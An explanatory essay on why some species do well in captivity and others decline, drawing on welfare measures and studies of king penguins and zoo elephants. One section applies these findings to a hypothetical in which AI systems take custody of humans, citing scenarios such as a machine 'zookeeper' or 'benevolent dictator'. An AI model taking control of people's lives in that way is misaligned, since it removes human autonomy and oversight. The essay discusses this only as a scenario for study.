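# Why some species thrive in captivity and others decline, and what this suggests about humans in AI custody

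## Why similar animals fare differently under the same care

Captivity is a life in which a keeper controls an animal's space, food, company and breeding. Zoos, farms, laboratories, breeding centres and private homes all keep animals this way. *Plastic animals in cages*, a 2013 paper by the animal welfare scientist Georgia Mason and colleagues, puts the number of captive wild and semiwild animals in the billions. Some species live long and breed freely under human care. Others, sometimes their close relatives, pace their enclosures, pull out their own feathers, lose their young or die early, even where the food is good and a vet is on call. Zoologists want to know why, because zoos have to decide which species they can keep decently and captive animals may be the last reserve of some threatened species. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked a similar question about which people would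 do well if AI systems one day fed, protected and managed human beings.

Captive animals thrive when they do at least as well, on several measures at once, as comparable free-living or semi-captive animals of the same kind. Survival alone is a poor guide, since a parrot can live for decades while plucking out its own feathers.

### What captivity supplies and what it restricts

*Freedom and Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2021) sorts the effects of captivity into "freedoms from" and "freedoms to". The Five Freedoms, a checklist from the UK's Farm Animal Welfare Council, contain both kinds. Four are freedoms from something bad: hunger and thirst; pain, injury and disease; discomfort; and fear and distress. The other is the freedom to behave normally. A well-run zoo can provide much of the "freedoms from" with regular meals, veterinary treatment, shelter from severe weather and a fence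 that keeps predators out. It has more trouble letting animals behave normally, because the keeper usually decides how much room an animal has, what it eats and when, which other animals it lives with and whether it breeds.

Wild animals are less free than they look. Heini Hediger, the Swiss zoologist whom Browning and Veit call arguably the founder of zoo biology, wrote that "the free animal does not live in freedom". Neighbours defend their boundaries, food and water tie an animal to certain places, and many animals walk the same tracks between those places at the same hours each day. Browning and Veit conclude that a large territory may show only how far an animal has to go to find enough to eat, in which case a small enclosure with everything it needs could be entirely sufficient. They also compare the well-fed captive to a lottery winner, since both have time for whatever they enjoy,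 provided there is something to do.

Browning and Veit admit that the argument does not work for every species. Some wide-ranging carnivores develop stereotypic behaviour (repetitive actions with no apparent function, such as pacing or bar-chewing, that are linked to poor current or past conditions) even when their keepers have met their other needs. For those animals, space, or something that comes with it, seems to matter in itself. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which species are like this, so Browning and Veit ask for side-by-side measurements of captive and wild animals.

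### Mason's two paradoxes

Mason's 2010 review, *Species differences in responses to captivity*, describes two paradoxes. The first is that some captive animals do worse than their wild relatives, even though they have steady food, medical care and no predators. Many captive animals do live longer and breed more, as one would expect, but zoo elephants, for example, have shortened lives and are a much-studied exception. The second is that one species can settle in captivity while a similar species declines under similar conditions.

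In Mason's 2010 review, ring-tailed lemurs do well in captivity, while gentle lemurs, which are small bamboo-eaters, do badly. Lorikeets adapt better than cockatoos, and kestrels better than sparrowhawks. These are one reviewer's judgements, and keepers have changed their methods since, so they may not reflect how these species fare now. Kestrels and sparrowhawks are both small birds of prey, but geneticists now place falcons, the kestrel's family, nearer to parrots than to hawks. A comparison of species therefore has to consider both way of life and ancestry.

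Newer figures for parrots show the same pattern. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021) report in *Nature calls* that 10 to 15% of pet parrots chew, pluck or eat their own feathers, sometimes until the skin is damaged. In grey parrots the share can reach 40%, but Senegal parrots, which are also African and live in similar homes, rarely do it. Cockatiels breed well and show little sign of stress, while the yellow-faced Amazon produces a fraction of the young it would raise in the wild. Cockatiels belong to the cockatoo family, so even "cockatoos do badly" is too broad a rule. Carnivores vary just as widely. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) point out in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* that American mink may breed on intensive fur farms, whereas polar bears and giant pandas can struggle in modern zoos.

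Captivity alone can't explain the harm, because ring-tailed lemurs and cockatiels do well in it. Grey parrots can lose their feathers even when they have food, medicine and safety. Differences between species must therefore matter, though how much is open to dispute. Poor breeding, for example, does not always mean distress. When Mellor and colleagues analysed records of 10,255 breeding pairs from 115 parrot species, the species with few birds in captivity had the lowest hatching rates. Inbreeding or a shortage of compatible mates could explain this even if the birds were content.

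### Evolutionary mismatch

The usual explanation for the paradoxes is evolutionary mismatch. A species inherits appetites, fears and habits that worked in its ancestors' surroundings, and natural selection is too slow to adjust them when those surroundings change fast. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) illustrates this with the human taste for sweet things. When food was scarce, sweetness marked ripe fruit and other rich sources of energy, and people who ate them on the spot benefited. The same impulse serves people less well in a supermarket, where sweet food is plentiful.

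Evolutionary mismatch has more than one definition. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, says it occurs when gene variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. This definition describes populations over generations. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) defines it as occurring when a change in the environment stops a biological trait, wholly or partly, from producing the effect for which selection preserved it. The second definition suits zoos better because it applies to a single animal as soon as it enters captivity.

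Wild parrots spend 40 to 75% of their active time foraging, Mellor and colleagues report, which means searching, choosing, climbing, cracking and peeling. A captive parrot often gets processed food in a dish, which provides the nutrients but removes most of the work. Whether the bird is worse off depends on what its species evolved to need. If only hunger drives a parrot to forage, a full dish is enough. But foraging may have become rewarding for its own sake, as Mellor and Mason (2023) suggest in *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing* for animals whose food takes long handling. Welfare scientists call this a behavioural need, and a dish of food leaves it unmet, however good the food is. Captivity thus meets some of a species' needs and frustrates others, so the same dish may do little harm to a species that eats quickly and much more to one that has evolved to work slowly for its food.

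A mismatch between captivity and the conditions a species evolved in does not always cause harm. An antelope's alertness to lions is useless in a paddock without lions, but it does the antelope little harm. Flexible species can also learn to cope with changes that more rigid species cannot. And mismatch is easy to blame after the fact, because any captive animal in poor health lives differently from its ancestors in many ways, and any of these can be made to look like the cause. Researchers can guard against this by making a prediction before they look at the results, as Mellor and colleagues did with companionship in parrots. Most parrots are highly social in the wild and many pet parrots live without another of their kind, so the most social species should have had the most trouble, but they did not. Either company matters less to these birds than expected, or the available measures of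 sociability (the size of feeding flocks and whether the birds roost together) were too crude to detect its effect.

### Species, care and individual history

An animal in captivity may pace because its species is predisposed to do badly there, because its care is poor, or because it had a bad start in life. These causes call for different remedies, and keepers can easily mistake one for another.

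In hoofed mammals, stereotypic behaviour was linked to both species and care. Lewis and colleagues, whose work Mellor and Mason review, pooled studies of this behaviour in 38 species. Species that naturally browse, eating the leaves of trees and shrubs, were more prone to it than species that graze on grass. Individuals were also more prone to it if they got concentrated feed, or separate meals instead of food at all hours. A zoo can change how it feeds its animals, but not their species' predisposition.

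An animal's past also affects how it fares, independently of its species and enclosure. *Plastic animals in cages* describes how animals born and raised in captivity may react less strongly to stress than members of the same species caught as adults. Early experience evidently prepares them for captivity. It can also harm them, since captive-reared animals tend to behave less flexibly and sometimes breed poorly. An animal may also keep pacing long after its conditions have improved, so a visitor who sees it pacing in a good enclosure would be wrong to blame the enclosure or the species.

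Separating the three is hard in practice because zoos hold few animals of each species, conditions vary between institutions, and researchers can seldom change something like enclosure size experimentally, as *Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare* (2016) explains. If every zoo kept its bears on bare concrete and gave its foxes thick cover, the bears would seem more delicate, and nobody could tell whether the species or its housing was responsible. Researchers who compare species therefore also record husbandry and check whether it could explain the pattern.

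A species' predisposition to do badly in captivity also depends on the care it receives. Browsing, for example, is a risk factor (a trait that predicts a worse response to captivity) under the diets that most zoos have fed browsers, but it might not be under a better diet. When people say that a species does badly in captivity, they nearly always mean captivity as keepers have practised it so far.

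### Comprehensive AI custody

Comprehensive AI custody is a hypothetical condition in which AI systems provide for people and control the main conditions of their lives: their food, safety, health and surroundings. Someone who relies on AI for most of their work but can walk away from it is dependent, but not in custody, which also requires a keeper that makes the decisions. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses an image of such dependence from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which humans are passengers on a cruise ship run by machines and gradually lose the knowledge to run their own civilisation. The definition of custody covers both cruel and kind keepers, whether or not people notice they are being kept. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios for life after advanced AI, which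 include a "benevolent dictator" whose strict rules most people welcome, a "protector god" so discreet that many doubt it exists, and a "zookeeper" whose human charges feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers in control that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". More recently, Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. This is an impression from conversations during a three-week stay, not a survey, but it suggests that how people would fare under AI control is no longer only a question for fiction.

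Captive animals are the main record of what happens when a more capable keeper provides for creatures with evolved needs and also controls their lives. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) uses humans' treatment of animals, which mixes care, control and use, as a model for how a superintelligent system might treat weaker beings. The paper focuses on the keeper's character. Welfare science has studied the animals themselves, across many species and under keepers who mostly meant well, and its first lesson is that good intentions and enough food do not ensure that animals thrive.

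Browning and Veit object to likening zoos to prisons, since prisons add punishment and deliberate unpleasantness to confinement. Their objection gives some support to comparing humans in AI custody with zoo animals. If the custodian were benevolent, a good zoo might be the closer parallel, and findings from prisoners would overstate the harm. The comparison is limited, however, because people, unlike lemurs, can know that they are kept and mind it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI able to interfere at will in human choices would make people unfree even if it never used that power badly, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets." This claim is about freedom, so figures on lifespan or pacing could not prove or refute it. A person might accept it in full and still want to know whether people in AI custody would be healthy and content.

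### The order of the judgement

Someone who has to judge whether a species will do well in captivity can proceed in this order:

1. Choose the measures of doing well, before seeing which ones flatter the zoo.
2. Compare captive animals with a suitable reference population on those measures.
3. Ask how much the species stood to gain from protection, since an animal that seldom dies young in the wild has little to gain from safety.
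4. Compare many species with one another by a phylogenetic comparative method, a statistical comparison that allows for shared ancestry, to find the traits that predict trouble.
5. Test rival explanations, such as feeding habits and brain size, against the same kind of evidence.
6. Allow for the temperament and upbringing of the individual animal.

For people the order has to change, because no population has ever lived in AI custody, so there is nothing to measure at the second step. We can instead assess humans on the risk factors found in animals, then look at people in institutions and confined crews, whose food, company and movements others already control. Any judgement about who would flourish in AI custody has to rest on those two sources.

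## Choosing measures of how well a species is doing

Mason and Veasey (2010), in *What Do Population-Level Welfare Indices Suggest About the Well-Being of Zoo Elephants?*, gathered figures on fertility, stillbirths, infant deaths, adult survival and stereotypic behaviour from zoos and other protected populations to judge how zoo elephants were faring. Poor welfare can worsen all of these figures, but Mason and Veasey warned that most also respond to things unrelated to welfare. Stress hormones and newer measures of ageing have the same problem. Anyone choosing among these measures needs to know what else could change each one, and does best to pick several that are distorted by different factors.

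### Survival

Survivorship, the share of a group still alive at each age, reflects every cause of death, including disease, accidents, fights, a bad diet and the slow damage of long-term stress. Deaths are easy to define and zoos record them, so the data are plentiful and fairly objective.

Average age at death is a poor measure of lifespan because it leaves out the animals that are still alive. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had records of 305 zoo penguins, 131 of them still alive. An average over the 174 dead birds would include every bird that died young but leave out many of those that will live longest. Survival analysis avoids this by counting each living bird as having survived to at least its present age.

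Survivorship does not reflect misery unless it kills the animal. It can also make welfare at a zoo with good vets look better than it is, because vets can keep a lame animal alive for years after it would have died in the wild, regardless of how it feels. For example, zoo carnivores often outlive wild ones, which shows that they are safer but not that they are content.

### Breeding and infant deaths

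Prolonged stress can shut down reproduction, because high levels of stress hormones suppress sex hormones. In *Chronic captivity stress in wild animals is highly species-specific*, Fischer and Romero (2019) reviewed studies of wild animals brought into captivity. In 17 of the 23 results on reproduction, the animals' capacity to breed fell. Even the house sparrow, which lives alongside people in the wild, does not readily breed in captivity. In one study, male sparrows had smaller testes and made less sperm after three months, and their beaks had turned from breeding-season black to winter brown. Most of the animals in the review were recent captives, so the 17 of 23 figure may not hold for animals born in zoos.

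Breeding figures can understate or overstate how well a species is doing. Keepers can limit births by separating the sexes or giving contraceptives, and a rare species may lack suitable mates, as some parrots probably do. Animals can also breed in conditions that few people would call good, as mink do on fur farms.

Infant deaths reveal trouble sooner than adult survival does, and they can point to stress in the mother, who may neglect or harm her young. In their study of carnivores, Bandeli and colleagues counted how many young from 13,518 zoo births between 2010 and 2019 died before they were 366 days old. Infection, inbreeding or inexperienced mothers can also raise the count. How helpless a species' young are at birth affects how many die under any conditions, so the team adjusted for the age at which each species' young open their eyes.

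### Stereotypic behaviour

Mason and Latham's survey *Can't stop, won't stop* (2023, first published in 2004) estimated that over 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform stereotypic behaviour. Much of it seems to begin with frustration, when an animal's surroundings prevent it from doing something it has a strong urge to do. Sows in bare stalls repeatedly chew with nothing in their mouths, bite the bars and root at the floor (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, *Stereotyped behaviors*, 2026). Pacing in carnivores may start as attempts to escape. Such behaviour tends to develop where animals have little control over their surroundings, according to *Changes in Stereotypies*.

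A bare cage may also alter how a young animal's brain develops. Animals reared in bare housing tend to show more perseveration, which means repeating a response after it is no longer appropriate. Such an animal might pace because it has trouble stopping anything it has started. The evidence is mixed. *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration* cites studies of songbirds, parrots and one strain of laboratory mouse in which the more stereotypic animals were also more perseverative. Researchers found no such link in starlings or in another strain of mouse. Changes in the brain may therefore explain some forms of stereotypic behaviour but not others.

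Stereotypic behaviour can outlast the conditions that caused it. An animal that has paced the same path thousands of times may keep doing so out of habit after the original frustration has gone, and a perseverative animal may keep repeating itself even in a better enclosure. Bandeli and colleagues note that once the behaviour is established, keepers find it hard to eliminate without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac).

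Mason and Latham compared stereotypic behaviour with other signs of welfare. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased the behaviour also made welfare worse. Yet within a poor environment, about 60% of accounts linked an individual's stereotypic behaviour with better welfare, and only about 20% with worse. So the behaviour is a fairly good sign that a place is bad, but a poor guide to which animal there is suffering most. One explanation is that the behaviour helps the animal cope. A sow that bites the bars gets some of the chewing she lacks, and repeating a movement may be calming in itself, as chanting a mantra can be.

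Mason and Latham advise against using simple frequencies of stereotypic behaviour to compare animals that differ in their biology, their history or the kind they perform. Bandeli's team reduced this problem by studying only carnivores and only route-tracing, in which an animal repeatedly walks or swims the same path. Even so, a species that paces twice as long as another is not necessarily twice as badly off. Mason had already argued in *Stereotypies and Suffering* (1991) that the amount of stereotypic behaviour need not match the degree of suffering, because some animals develop the behaviour more readily than others.

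### Inactive animals

An animal that never paces may be no better off than one that does. *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice* describes how some laboratory mice respond to poor housing by lying motionless for long periods. People can easily overlook these mice because they do nothing odd.

*Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice* (Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 62 female mice kept in pairs, some in small, nearly bare cages and others in larger ones with running wheels, tunnels and things to gnaw. Mice were still for at least 15 seconds with their eyes open in 2.2% of observations in the bare cages and 0.9% in the furnished ones. They did this more after being moved from a furnished cage to a bare one, and generally less after the opposite move. The mice that did it most also had fewer new nerve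 cells in one part of the hippocampus, a brain region where some people with depression also seem to produce fewer. However, the cell counts came from only 29 mice and the behaviour was rare even in bare cages, so the parallel with depression is tentative.

Stillness can also be a good sign. *Doing nothing and what it looks like*, a study of cattle, points out that resting animals may be relaxed or basking in the sun. Pinyon jays, which are social birds, became less active when they lived in pairs, but *Less activity means improved welfare?* attributes this to a drop in stereotypic behaviour. Counting active minutes would have made this improvement look like a decline. Observers therefore need to record whether a still animal is asleep, resting comfortably, or staring ahead and ignoring everything around it.

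### Stress hormones

Glucocorticoids, such as cortisol, are hormones that direct the body's resources towards surviving an emergency. Their levels rise within minutes of a stressful event, so researchers can use them to check whether a particular event, such as a move, disturbed an animal. But catching the animal to take blood also raises them, so researchers try to draw the sample within three minutes. Testing droppings instead avoids this problem and reflects levels over several hours or days.

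Fischer and Romero collected 59 results comparing these hormones in captive and free-living animals. Levels were higher at the end of the captive period in 42% of them, unchanged in 17% and lower in 14%. In the rest, levels rose at first and then fell back. The fewest studies found raised levels at roughly two weeks, which is about how long many laboratories give new animals to settle in. After three months or more, though, levels were still high in 5 of 11 species.

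The same glucocorticoid level can have different causes. High levels can be a sign of lasting stress, but because glucocorticoids also regulate metabolism, high levels may only mean that an animal's energy needs have changed. Low levels may mean that the stress has eased or that the adrenal glands can no longer produce enough hormone. Even normal levels can be misleading. In African green monkeys, glucocorticoids were high for only a day after capture, but after 45 days the adrenal glands had almost doubled in mass.

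Hormonal and behavioural measures can also conflict. Stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing, usually occurs without a rise in cortisol, according to *Changes in Stereotypies*, so a normal cortisol level is no reason to ignore it.

### Biological ageing

A blood sample shows how an animal is doing now, but a keeper may want to know how its whole life has gone. In *Can biomarkers of biological age be used to assess cumulative lifetime experience?*, Bateson and Poirier (2019) suggest looking at biological age, which is how worn an animal's body is compared with others of its kind. One study of 38-year-old New Zealanders put their biological ages between 28 and 61. In people, stress, broken sleep and poor food go with faster ageing, and safety and support with slower ageing, so an animal that is old for its years has probably had a worse life. Bateson and Poirier favour two signs of ageing, the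 shortening of telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) and the shrinking of the hippocampus.

An epigenetic clock estimates an animal's age from chemical tags on its DNA. These tags, called methyl groups, help control which genes are active, and at some sites they become more or less common with age. Researchers take blood from animals of known age, fit a statistical model that predicts age from the tags, and compare each animal's predicted age with its real one. If the model predicts an age of thirteen for a ten-year-old bird, the bird's epigenetic age is three years ahead of its real age.

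Biological age has no absolute scale, so an animal's estimated biological age depends on which animals researchers compare it with. Also, not everything that ages an animal feels bad. Bateson and Poirier point out that a monkey rewarded with sweets may enjoy them and still end up fat, with rotten teeth.

### Mason's three checks

Mason's 2010 review gives three checks to make before comparing species: whether their normal values differ, whether they respond to stress differently, and whether people keep them differently.

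Deaths before the age of one show why normal values matter. Bandeli and colleagues give these figures for three carnivores:

| Species | Deaths in zoos | Deaths in the wild | Zoo compared with wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | under 26% | 39–76% | at least 13 points lower |
| Polar bear | 51.7% | about 45% | about 7 points higher |
| Grey seal | 63% | about 40–60% | about 3 to 23 points higher |

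On the zoo figures alone, red foxes do best and grey seals worst, with polar bears 11 points better than the seals. After subtracting the wild figures, the foxes still come first, and they are the only one of the three species whose young die less often in zoos than in the wild. Which species comes last depends on the estimate of wild seal pup mortality. If it is 40%, the seals do much worse than the polar bears. If it is 60%, the zoo figure for seals is only 3 points higher than the wild one, and the bears come last. The two species change places at about 56%, well within the estimated range.

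The wild figures are rough. Field biologists can easily miss cubs that die in a den, which would make the wild look safer than it is. Counting those deaths could eliminate the polar bears' 7-point disadvantage in captivity and would probably increase the foxes' advantage.

Species also differ in how they respond to stress. In a study of newly caught rhinos that Fischer and Romero include, stress hormones rose in white rhinos but fell below the starting level in black rhinos, after an early spike in many of them. Sex hormones dropped in both species. Someone who measured only stress hormones might have concluded that black rhinos took captivity well. Under stress, one species may pace, while another plucks its feathers or sits still. Even strains of mice differ. Trevarthen and colleagues found that, in bare cages, brown DBA/2J mice sat motionless more than black C57BL/6J mice, although earlier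 experiments had found the reverse or no difference. Using several measures makes researchers less likely to mistake a species for healthy because it shows stress in an unexpected way.

The last check is whether differences in husbandry could explain the pattern. Their effect can be large, since the mice sat motionless more than twice as often in bare cages as in furnished ones. Bandeli's team recorded how much cover each species typically had and whether keepers tried to make feeding more interesting. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but unrecorded differences could still have affected them.

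### Long lives and fast ageing in king penguins

King penguins in zoos do well on one measure and badly on another. In the wild, they swim up to 1,200 km in a few days to find food, and between trips they fast for weeks while breeding. In zoos, they eat fish regularly and exercise far less. Cristofari and colleagues liken this change to people's shift to a sedentary Western lifestyle.

They first compared survival in 1,895 wild birds of known age and 305 zoo birds. Half of the zoo males lived past about 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 years for wild males, and the figures for females were almost the same. The hazard ratio was 0.46, so at any given age, a zoo bird's risk of dying was a little under half that of a wild bird.

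The researchers then built an epigenetic clock from 64 blood samples, with some birds sampled more than once. Wild males on Possession Island in the southern Indian Ocean provided 34 samples, and zoo-hatched males in Zürich and Tenerife provided 30. The researchers chose males because a wild male takes the first turn on the egg and fasts for at least six weeks, so his life differs most from that of a zoo bird.

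In the main analysis by Cristofari's team, the zoo birds' epigenetic age was 6.5 years ahead of the wild birds'. Fitting this model involved looking for a gap between the two groups, so the researchers also tried other methods, all of which gave smaller gaps. A clock built only from zoo birds gave 6.3 years, and one built only from wild birds gave 3.8. The simplest method, which averaged 9,839 sites that change with age and used no information about where a bird lived, gave 2.6. The team concluded that the true gap probably lies between 2.6 and 6.5 years, in a species that can live for about 40.

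Zoo birds can live longer even if their bodies age faster, because many wild penguins starve at sea or are killed by predators before they can die of old age. Zoo birds might also only appear to age faster, because frail birds die sooner in the wild and leave only the more youthful ones to sample. If so, the gap between zoo and wild birds should grow with age. The researchers found no sign that it did, though 64 samples are too few to rule out a modest effect.

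Faster ageing also doesn't have to mean that the birds are unhappy. The zoo penguins were not overweight, and the tags on a gene for the stress-hormone receptor, if anything, suggested less stress. Lack of exercise, constant food or disrupted daily rhythms might age an otherwise calm bird. Biological age is therefore a less reliable record of how an animal has felt, at least for a species whose body evolved for long swims and long fasts.

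The study has other limits. All the wild samples came from one colony, because no other wild population has birds of known age across the whole lifespan. Nearly all the birds were adults of breeding age, so the gap may have opened when they were chicks. Every bird was alive when sampled, and nobody yet knows whether those with an older epigenetic age die sooner. No independently tested clock exists for king penguins. The researchers tried their method on 64 men, half of them smokers, and it distinguished the two groups. But they had picked fast-ageing smokers and slow-ageing non-smokers, which made the test easier than the one with penguins.

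### When the measures disagree

One way to handle such conflicts is to combine the measures into a single score. Bateson and Poirier object that these scores depend on weights that nobody has tested. For penguins, researchers would have to decide how many extra years of life make up for a body that ages faster, and their conclusion would depend on that choice.

A better rule is to keep the measures separate and compare each with the reference population. A species counts as thriving only if it does at least as well as that population on survival, on breeding or infant deaths, and on at least one measure of behaviour or physical condition. A good result on one measure does not cancel a bad result on another. A bad result counts unless there is evidence for a harmless explanation, such as a low birth rate caused by contraception or pacing caused by an earlier, worse enclosure. The measure must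 also be able to reveal a problem for a good result to count, so the absence of pacing is not evidence of thriving in a species that responds to stress by sitting still.

By this rule, polar bears do badly. Their cubs seem to die at least as often in zoos as in the wild, and the bears that pace do so in about half of all observations. Red foxes do well on infant deaths but need good results on the other measures to count as thriving. King penguins live much longer in zoos, but they breed less and seem to age faster. They do not count as thriving unless it turns out that zoos are limiting their breeding on purpose and the faster ageing does them no harm.

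## Comparing captive animals with free-living ones: elephants

In 2008 a team of biologists reported that African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of about 17 years, compared with 56 in a Kenyan national park. In July 2026 another team reported that zoo elephants now survive about as well as that park's elephants, or better. Both reports can be right, because they cover different decades, measure lifespan differently and differ in how they treat deaths caused by people.

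### How a survival curve works

A survival curve shows the percentage of animals that survive to each age. It starts at 100% and drops whenever an animal dies. As in the king penguin study, an animal that is still alive counts only up to its present age.

Suppose a zoo register lists ten female elephants followed from birth. Two died at age 1, and four others died at 20, 30, 40 and 50. The remaining four are alive and aged 5 to 15.

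| Age | Elephants followed to this age | Deaths | Share that survive this age | Survivorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 20% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

At each death, the researcher multiplies the previous survivorship by the share of elephants followed to that age that survived it. Only four elephants have been followed to age 20, because the four youngsters have not reached it. One of the four older elephants dies at 20, so survivorship falls to three-quarters of 80%, or 60%. The youngsters, which statisticians call censored, count as survivors of infancy and then leave the calculation without counting as deaths.

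The median lifespan is the age at which survivorship first falls to half or less, which here is 30 years. Life expectancy is the average length of life, calculated as the area under the survivorship curve, which here is 28.2 years. Leaving out the two calves that died at age 1 raises life expectancy to 35 years but doesn't change the median. A published life expectancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes infants.

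A wild-caught calf imported at age 3 must already have survived to 3, so counting it from birth would make survival among young zoo elephants look higher than it is. Researchers therefore count each wild-caught elephant only from its age on arrival.

The right-hand end of the curve usually depends on very few animals. In the example, a single death at 40 halves survivorship. Researchers therefore publish each median with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. For elephants, these intervals can be wide.

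### The 2008 comparison

Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, used records of 786 female elephants that lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. They compared the 302 African elephants with 1,089 free-living females in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, and the 484 Asian elephants with 2,905 females working for the state logging industry in Myanmar. The logging elephants are also captive, but they live in the climate and forests of their native range.

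| Females | Median lifespan in years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 | 16.4 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 | 33.8 to 40.3 |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 | 51.5 to unknown |
| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 | 17.7 to 34.0 |
| Asian, born in captivity in Myanmar | 41.7 | 38.2 to 44.6 |

These medians include calves that died after a live birth but not stillbirths or premature births. Newspapers and campaigners have repeated the 16.9 figure, though it is the weakest number in the study. The upper end of its confidence interval is unknown because too few zoo-born African females had lived long enough to estimate it. For Asian elephants, the upper end is 34 years.

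The zoo medians also cover only a minority of zoo elephants, because a median lifespan from birth has to leave out those that came from the wild. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, a longer manuscript by Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues on the same populations, puts the captive-born share of female zoo elephants at 6.7% in 1960 and 18.6% in 2004. Mason and Veasey therefore call the medians "merely descriptive".

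The stronger evidence comes from comparing death rates within age groups, which let the team include the wild-caught animals. Between the ages of 1 and 10, African females died at similar rates in zoos and in Amboseli, as did captive-born Asian females in zoos and in Myanmar. But African females over 10 died sooner in zoos than in Amboseli, even when the Amboseli figures included elephants killed by people. Survival among these zoo females had improved over the years, but in 2005 their risk of dying at a given age was still 2.8 times the risk of natural death for females in Amboseli (confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5). Captive-born Asian adults in zoos had more than four times the risk of those in Myanmar, and the team found no clear improvement over time. Even if the medians were off by many years, these comparisons would still show that zoo elephants were dying too early as adults.

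### Deaths in the first year

Elephants' first calves are more likely to die young than later ones, both in zoos and outside them, so Clubb's team analysed first-time and experienced mothers separately. The figures cover live-born female calves that died before their first birthday. The Amboseli figures exclude deaths caused by people.

| Mothers | European zoos | Reference population |
|---|---|---|
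| African, first calf | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 29 of 164 (17.7%) |
| African, later calves | 0 of 7 (0%) | 41 of 604 (6.8%) |
| Asian, first calf | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 34 of 257 (13.2%) |
| Asian, later calves | 5 of 27 (18.5%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) |

Asian elephant calves died two to three times as often in zoos as in Myanmar. Stillbirths and premature births widened the gap. A first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that was alive a year later, compared with 83% in Myanmar.

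The team found no reliable difference for African calves, but the zoo sample was tiny. The table includes seven later calves and leaves out four more whose records end before their first birthday. If all four had died, the death rate would have been 36% instead of zero.

Clubb's team listed long labours, neglect by the mother, infanticide and a herpesvirus as the main causes of infant death in zoos. The virus is especially dangerous to Asian elephants. In December 2008, *Scientific American* reported that it had recently killed Mac, a two-year-old at the Houston Zoo. Zein (2026) reports in *Baby elephant at National Zoo helps lead fight against deadly disease* that the virus is still the leading cause of death in young Asian elephants.

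Infanticide is more likely than a death from a virus to be a sign that the mother was stressed. It is very rare in Amboseli and among the timber elephants, and Mason and Veasey think that isolating or chaining a mother around the time of birth could contribute to it in zoos. Even then, the cause might be a few days of stress rather than poor welfare throughout the mother's life.

### Birth in a zoo and moves between zoos

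Among adult female Asian elephants in zoos, those born there died earlier than those caught in the wild. This is surprising, because the wild-born elephants had endured capture and a long journey. Half of them had arrived by the age of about 3.4, and from then on they lived in the same kind of place as the zoo-born elephants. Clubb and colleagues concluded that whatever shortened the lives of the zoo-born elephants must have happened in the womb or early infancy.

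Zoo-born elephants were more likely than wild-born ones to have been born recently and to have had first-time mothers, but neither fact predicted how long they lived as adults. Wild-born elephants may instead have lived longer in zoos because capture killed the weaker calves and only hardy ones reached the zoos. The timber elephants provide a partial test of this explanation. Among adult females, wild-born ones that had survived the first eight years after capture lived about as long as captive-born ones. If capture had selected strongly for hardiness, the wild-born females should have lived longer, unless the lasting harm of capture cancelled out the advantage.

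Moving between zoos also seemed to be dangerous. In the four years after an Asian elephant moved, its risk of dying was 50% higher than in later years. In the longer manuscript, the effect appeared in the first year after a first move and lasted up to six years after a second. There were too few African elephants to run the same test on them. But zoos don't choose at random which elephants to move, and they may be more likely to move one that is sick or fights with its herd. Mason and Veasey therefore wanted records of the elephants' health from before the moves.

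Clubb's team proposed that stress and obesity were the most likely causes of these problems. Zoo elephants often lived in bare enclosures and unstable groups, and the team reported that the adults were fatter than elephants in their native countries. Zoo-born Asian calves were also heavier and fatter than calves in timber camps. This would fit with damage that begins before birth, since overweight human babies have a higher risk of heart disease and diabetes later in life. But the team couldn't tell from its records of births, moves and deaths whether stress or obesity killed any particular elephant.

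### Choosing the reference population

Mason and Veasey refused to compare zoo elephants with wild populations that suffered from poaching, drought or human encroachment. They argued that these populations set too low a standard for a good zoo. A zoo provides food, safety and veterinary care, so its elephants should do at least as well as those in a well-protected park.

People had speared, shot or accidentally killed 142 of the female elephants at Amboseli. In their main comparison, Clubb's team treated each of these elephants as censored on the day it died, as though the researchers had lost sight of it. This raised the median lifespan by 20 years, from 35.9 to 56.0. The typical zoo-born female in the study lived less than 20 years.

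The data on timber elephants needed a similar correction. Of the wild-born ones, 1,344 had been captured and "broken", or harshly tamed for work, and their death rate stayed high for up to eight years afterwards. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* (Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues, 2018), a study of 5,150 timber elephants, also found higher mortality among the captured ones. When Clubb's team included the deaths that followed capture, wild-caught adults survived about equally well in zoos and in Myanmar, but when the team left out the first eight years after capture, the Myanmar elephants lived significantly longer.

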